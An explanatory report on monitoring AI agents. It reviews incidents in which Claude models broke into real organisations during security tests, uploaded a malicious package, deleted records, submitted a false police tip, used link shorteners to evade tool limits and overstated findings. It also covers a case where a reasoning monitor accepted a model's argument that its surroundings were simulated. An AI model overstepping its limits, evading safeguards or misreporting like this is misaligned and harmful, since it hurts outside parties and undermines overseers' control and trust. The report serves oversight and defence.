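| Security tests, from January 2026 | Claude models broke into real organizations' systems in four incidents | Three on July 24, the fourth in August | Anthropic, from stored transcripts | Many separate runs, of which few received a review |
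| False police tip, July 18, 2026 | Claude sent invented information about a murder to a police website | September 28 | Anthropic, which has a transcript; police later found the tip in the site's records | One agent, and probably too little review of automated tests |
| Other actions disclosed in October 2026 | Claude ran commands on a university server, submitted real forms and reached data behind a fee | Late September, for at least some | Anthropic; record unclear | Separate agents, with no sign that interaction hid anything |

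### An attack divided among agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework tracked the whole attack and gave sub-agents small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

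The division of labor helped hide this attack, because a check on each step would have covered only a small job. But the attackers also posed as employees of security firms doing authorized tests, and that story might have fooled a single agent doing the whole job. Anthropic did not compare the campaign with one run by a single agent, so nobody can tell how much the division of labor helped.

Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack but does not specify which record or rule triggered the alert. One plausible signal is speed, since at its peak the framework made thousands of requests, at several per second, faster than any person could. A monitor would have to count requests over time to find that signal, because reading them individually would not reveal it.

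Anthropic took another ten days to map the extent of the attacks, banning accounts and notifying victims as it identified them. It could compare the attacks on different targets because the requests all went to its own model. A victim would have had records of only its own intrusion, and Anthropic could not see activity on any other models the group may have used.

The agents also wrote detailed files on the services they had discovered and the passwords they had stolen. These files would have misled an investigator who relied on them, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

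### Advice that a person carried out

At Meta, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer without permission. When an employee followed the advice, large amounts of data became accessible to engineers not authorized to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relays a report by The Information, puts the exposure at over two hours, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* puts it at nearly two. Meta confirmed that an incident occurred and gave it the company's second-highest severity rating.

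Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe this as a case of an agent exposing data, which leaves out the person who changed the access permissions. The agent's trace might have ended with a forum post, so a monitor covering only agents could have flagged the unapproved post but not the exposure. Detecting the exposure would have required a record of all changes to access permissions, including those made by people.

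### Test runs that nobody had read

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test environment. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI agent spent five days breaking into outside computers to reach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for answers to the test. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar.

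Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude was working on a *capture-the-flag* exercise, where a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's systems. A third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, scanned about 9,000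 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 runs on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, so the stored transcripts contained enough evidence to reveal the break-ins quickly once Anthropic searched them. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had detected anything. PyPI's own security system removed the malicious package after about an hour but could not connect it to Anthropic's test.

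*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August, explains why nobody had looked earlier. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. A review of a random 5% of runs would have a 5% chance of including an incident that occurred in a single run, and a 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% chance of including at least one of the four runs that attacked the same company.

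In a September assessment, Anthropic found that every run involved a single copy of Claude that did not try to coordinate with others, so the runs are not evidence that interaction between agents hides attacks. The four runs against one company were separate attempts at the same exercise. The runs were also tests with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, so they are weak evidence of how well Anthropic monitors its customers' agents.

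In a related case, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. The institute found no escape from the test environment and no resulting harm.

### Revising the first account

Anthropic's first review did not capture the full extent of the incidents. It relied on a search by AI agents and left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident in those transcripts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. The September assessment adds that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July report does not mention.

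Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken one person almost 400 years of full-time work. Five minutes would probably be too short for the runs with the four incidents, which each contained 10 to 34 hours of an agent's work.

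Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from points in the recorded run. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's behavior unless that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and accepted that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their own statements.

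The company noticed the first three incidents on July 24 but took until September to understand them better, although it had the full transcripts throughout.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude filled in the police department's form as if it might have information about the case. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude claimed to remember someone matching "the description", although the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms.

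Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster reporting alone would have saved at most nine days.

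The police already had a record of the tip, which the website had marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The spam filter prevented harm, but nobody at the department knew that an AI model had written the message until Anthropic said so.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this kind of behavior and three others: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages. The company judged that the cases had minimal impact and notified the government agencies whose sites were involved. Link shorteners could also make monitoring harder, because a log of only the requested addresses would contain the shortener's address instead of the final destination.

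Nothing in these accounts suggests that agents concealed one another's actions. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police* mentions, only in passing, earlier incidents in which agents took over unsanctioned platforms to communicate with one another. Those incidents might be better evidence of how agents interact.

### Testing monitors on past incidents

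Anthropic also tested whether monitors would have caught the three break-ins it reported in July. New monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behavior. The anti-hacking filters that accompany Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three break-ins, and the filters in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two.

Another set of monitors read the models' written reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents but missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Mythos 5. The model had argued persuasively that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted the argument and so found no real harm. This happened without an attacker trying to deceive the monitor. A second monitor given only the actions and network records would protect against this failure, but it would lack evidence that is useful in other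 cases.

These tests are encouraging but easier than real monitoring, because the company already knew what had gone wrong. Blocking known incidents doesn't show how well the monitors would handle different ones, or how much harmless work they would interrupt.

A monitor also needs a description of what the agent is allowed to do. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt and to give the monitor the same information. If a run goes beyond those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the test. The company's own new filter blocks suspicious actions earlier, before the tool runs. Each break-in happened during a run of at least ten hours, so a live alarm could have left plenty of time to intervene.

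### What law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act has rules for *high-risk* systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Such a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Its provider and the organizations that use it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people overseeing it must be able to interpret and override its output, and to stop the system. The purchasing system would probably fall outside these rules, because paying suppliers is not one of the listed uses.

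The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. A company planning around the duties should check the amended text for the current dates.

Six months may be too short for an investigation. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, when a company that kept logs for only six months could already have deleted the evidence. The Act also does not specify identifiers that would connect one agent's log with another's, so a company could keep the required logs and still be unable to trace an attack from one agent to another.

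The Act separately requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. After the October disclosures, the public affairs director of the US Federal Trade Commission wrote that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional", The Times of Israel reports. Neither a 15-day reporting deadline nor the Commission's demand would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic discovered the false tip, because companies can only report incidents they know about.

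Other official and professional guidance is voluntary. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organizations to monitor AI systems in use and plan for incidents and recovery. NIST's more recent principles for agent identity also call for recording actions in a log that the agent cannot alter. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, included untraceable actions and overloaded human reviewers in its 2025 list of threats to agents. Its later list of the ten main risks for agents includes insecure communication between agents and failures that spread from one agent to another.

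According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls for monitoring agents' written reasoning as well as their inputs and outputs, to find unsafe plans before agents act on them. The Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to rely on the written reasoning alone.

### How well security frameworks cover multi-agent systems

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how fully such guidance covers multi-agent systems. They grouped about 1,700 possible threats into 193 main items in nine categories, then scored 16 frameworks against every item on a three-point scale.

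OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first overall, at 65.3%, and also led on system design. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office led on development and operation, the stage when monitoring takes place. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

OWASP's 65.3% is more likely a share of the highest possible score than the share of threats it covers. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers the majority of any category, so OWASP could not cover 65.3% of the whole list. On a scale from 1 to 3, 65.3% would correspond to an average of 1.96, slightly below the 2 that they treat as the minimum to expect. A framework that covered none of the threats would still get 33%.

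"Timing and Monitoring", one of the nine categories, must have an average score of at least 1.340, because the two categories with the worst coverage were unpredictability (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). Still, no framework covered most of "Timing and Monitoring".

These scores involve a lot of judgment. For example, one reviewer might give full marks to a framework that asks for logs of agents' actions, while another might deduct a point because the framework does not mention messages between agents. The choice of threats also affects the scores. Two items describe software that runs tools invisibly when a user accepts a suggestion, so a framework that overlooks this problem loses marks twice. One certified professional carried out the initial expert review of the AI-generated list. The study helps identify topics that guidance may miss, but small differences in score between frameworks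 mean little. It also evaluates what frameworks recommend, which may be quite different from what companies do.

### The cost of checking everything

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that regulators are assuming a mature monitoring infrastructure that does not yet exist. The need for it is growing because agents increasingly use tools that let them act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments. These tools rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026.

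Having another model check the records is a further cost on top of storing them. Anthropic's early filters for harmful content added 23% to the cost of running a model. The company cut this to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first flagged.

The saving can be illustrated with invented figures. If a full check adds 23% to costs, a light check adds 0.5%, and the light check sends 2% of traffic to the full check, the total added cost is 0.5% + 0.02 × 23% ≈ 1%. But the full check never examines attacks that the light check misses. If the light check catches 90% of attacks and the full check catches 95% of those, the two together catch about 86%. Attacks made of harmless-looking fragments are especially likely to get past the light check.

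Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring risky agents more heavily than others. They cite network engineers' practice of recording only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for measuring volume but, as with stored traces, it can omit the records that connect the parts of an attack.

Ranking agents by risk can also fail when the agents work together. If the purchasing company closely monitored only the agent that moves money, the payment agent, it would miss the email agent's false note.

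### Too many alerts for the staff

Someone still has to decide what each alarm means. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and miss important ones. They also cite a 71% burnout rate among these analysts, but burnout can have many causes and does not measure how many alerts go unread.

Reviewing agents' actions may take longer than reviewing ordinary security alerts, because the reviewer has to understand the agent's work. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to check new clients, where a reviewer must judge whether a decision was defensible or discriminatory. If such a bank took on 2,000 clients a day and its monitor flagged 2% of cases, there would be 40 cases a day to review. At five minutes each, they would take just over three hours. At 45 minutes each, they would take 30 hours, or six hours each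 for five reviewers.

Anthropic had a similar bottleneck with the tasks it uses to train models. By spring 2026, it was creating tasks faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to decide what to do about every task its monitors flagged. The company stopped making changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in training longer. This shows that a detector's success rate can overstate how many problems a company catches, although these problems were not attacks.

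The way software presents a decision can make mistakes more likely. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that reduce a complicated operation to a phrase such as "Update customer record". An employee who saw "Update supplier record" in the purchasing system would have little reason to object. If the screen also showed the old and new account numbers and the outside email the change came from, the employee would be more likely to call the supplier.

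Some approval systems also let an action proceed if nobody answers in time. With a two-hour limit, an action submitted for approval on Friday evening could go ahead before anyone returns on Monday. Nguyen and colleagues recommend rejecting requests that time out. This may delay genuine work over a weekend, but it prevents actions from being approved just because staff are away.

### Different records in different companies

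Even a company with enough staff may not hold the evidence it needs. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that records of agents' work belong to several organizations that do not share them. This was true in the recent incidents. The Philadelphia police had the false tip but not the transcript that explained it. PyPI had the malicious package, the security company had the affected systems, and Anthropic had the record of the run that connected them.

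Srikumar and Nguyen want a common format for traces, with built-in privacy rules, but a format wouldn't require anyone to share their traces. Unless an agent identifies itself when it acts, the victim usually has to wait for its operator to notice and get in touch. An operator's name and a run number on the submitted form would have let the police contact Anthropic in July, but only if someone had read the message, which the website had marked as spam.

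Some people argue that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only for failures that someone has predicted. The security tests support both views. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But nobody noticed that the isolation had failed, and checking the network records for outside connections could have revealed this during the January run.
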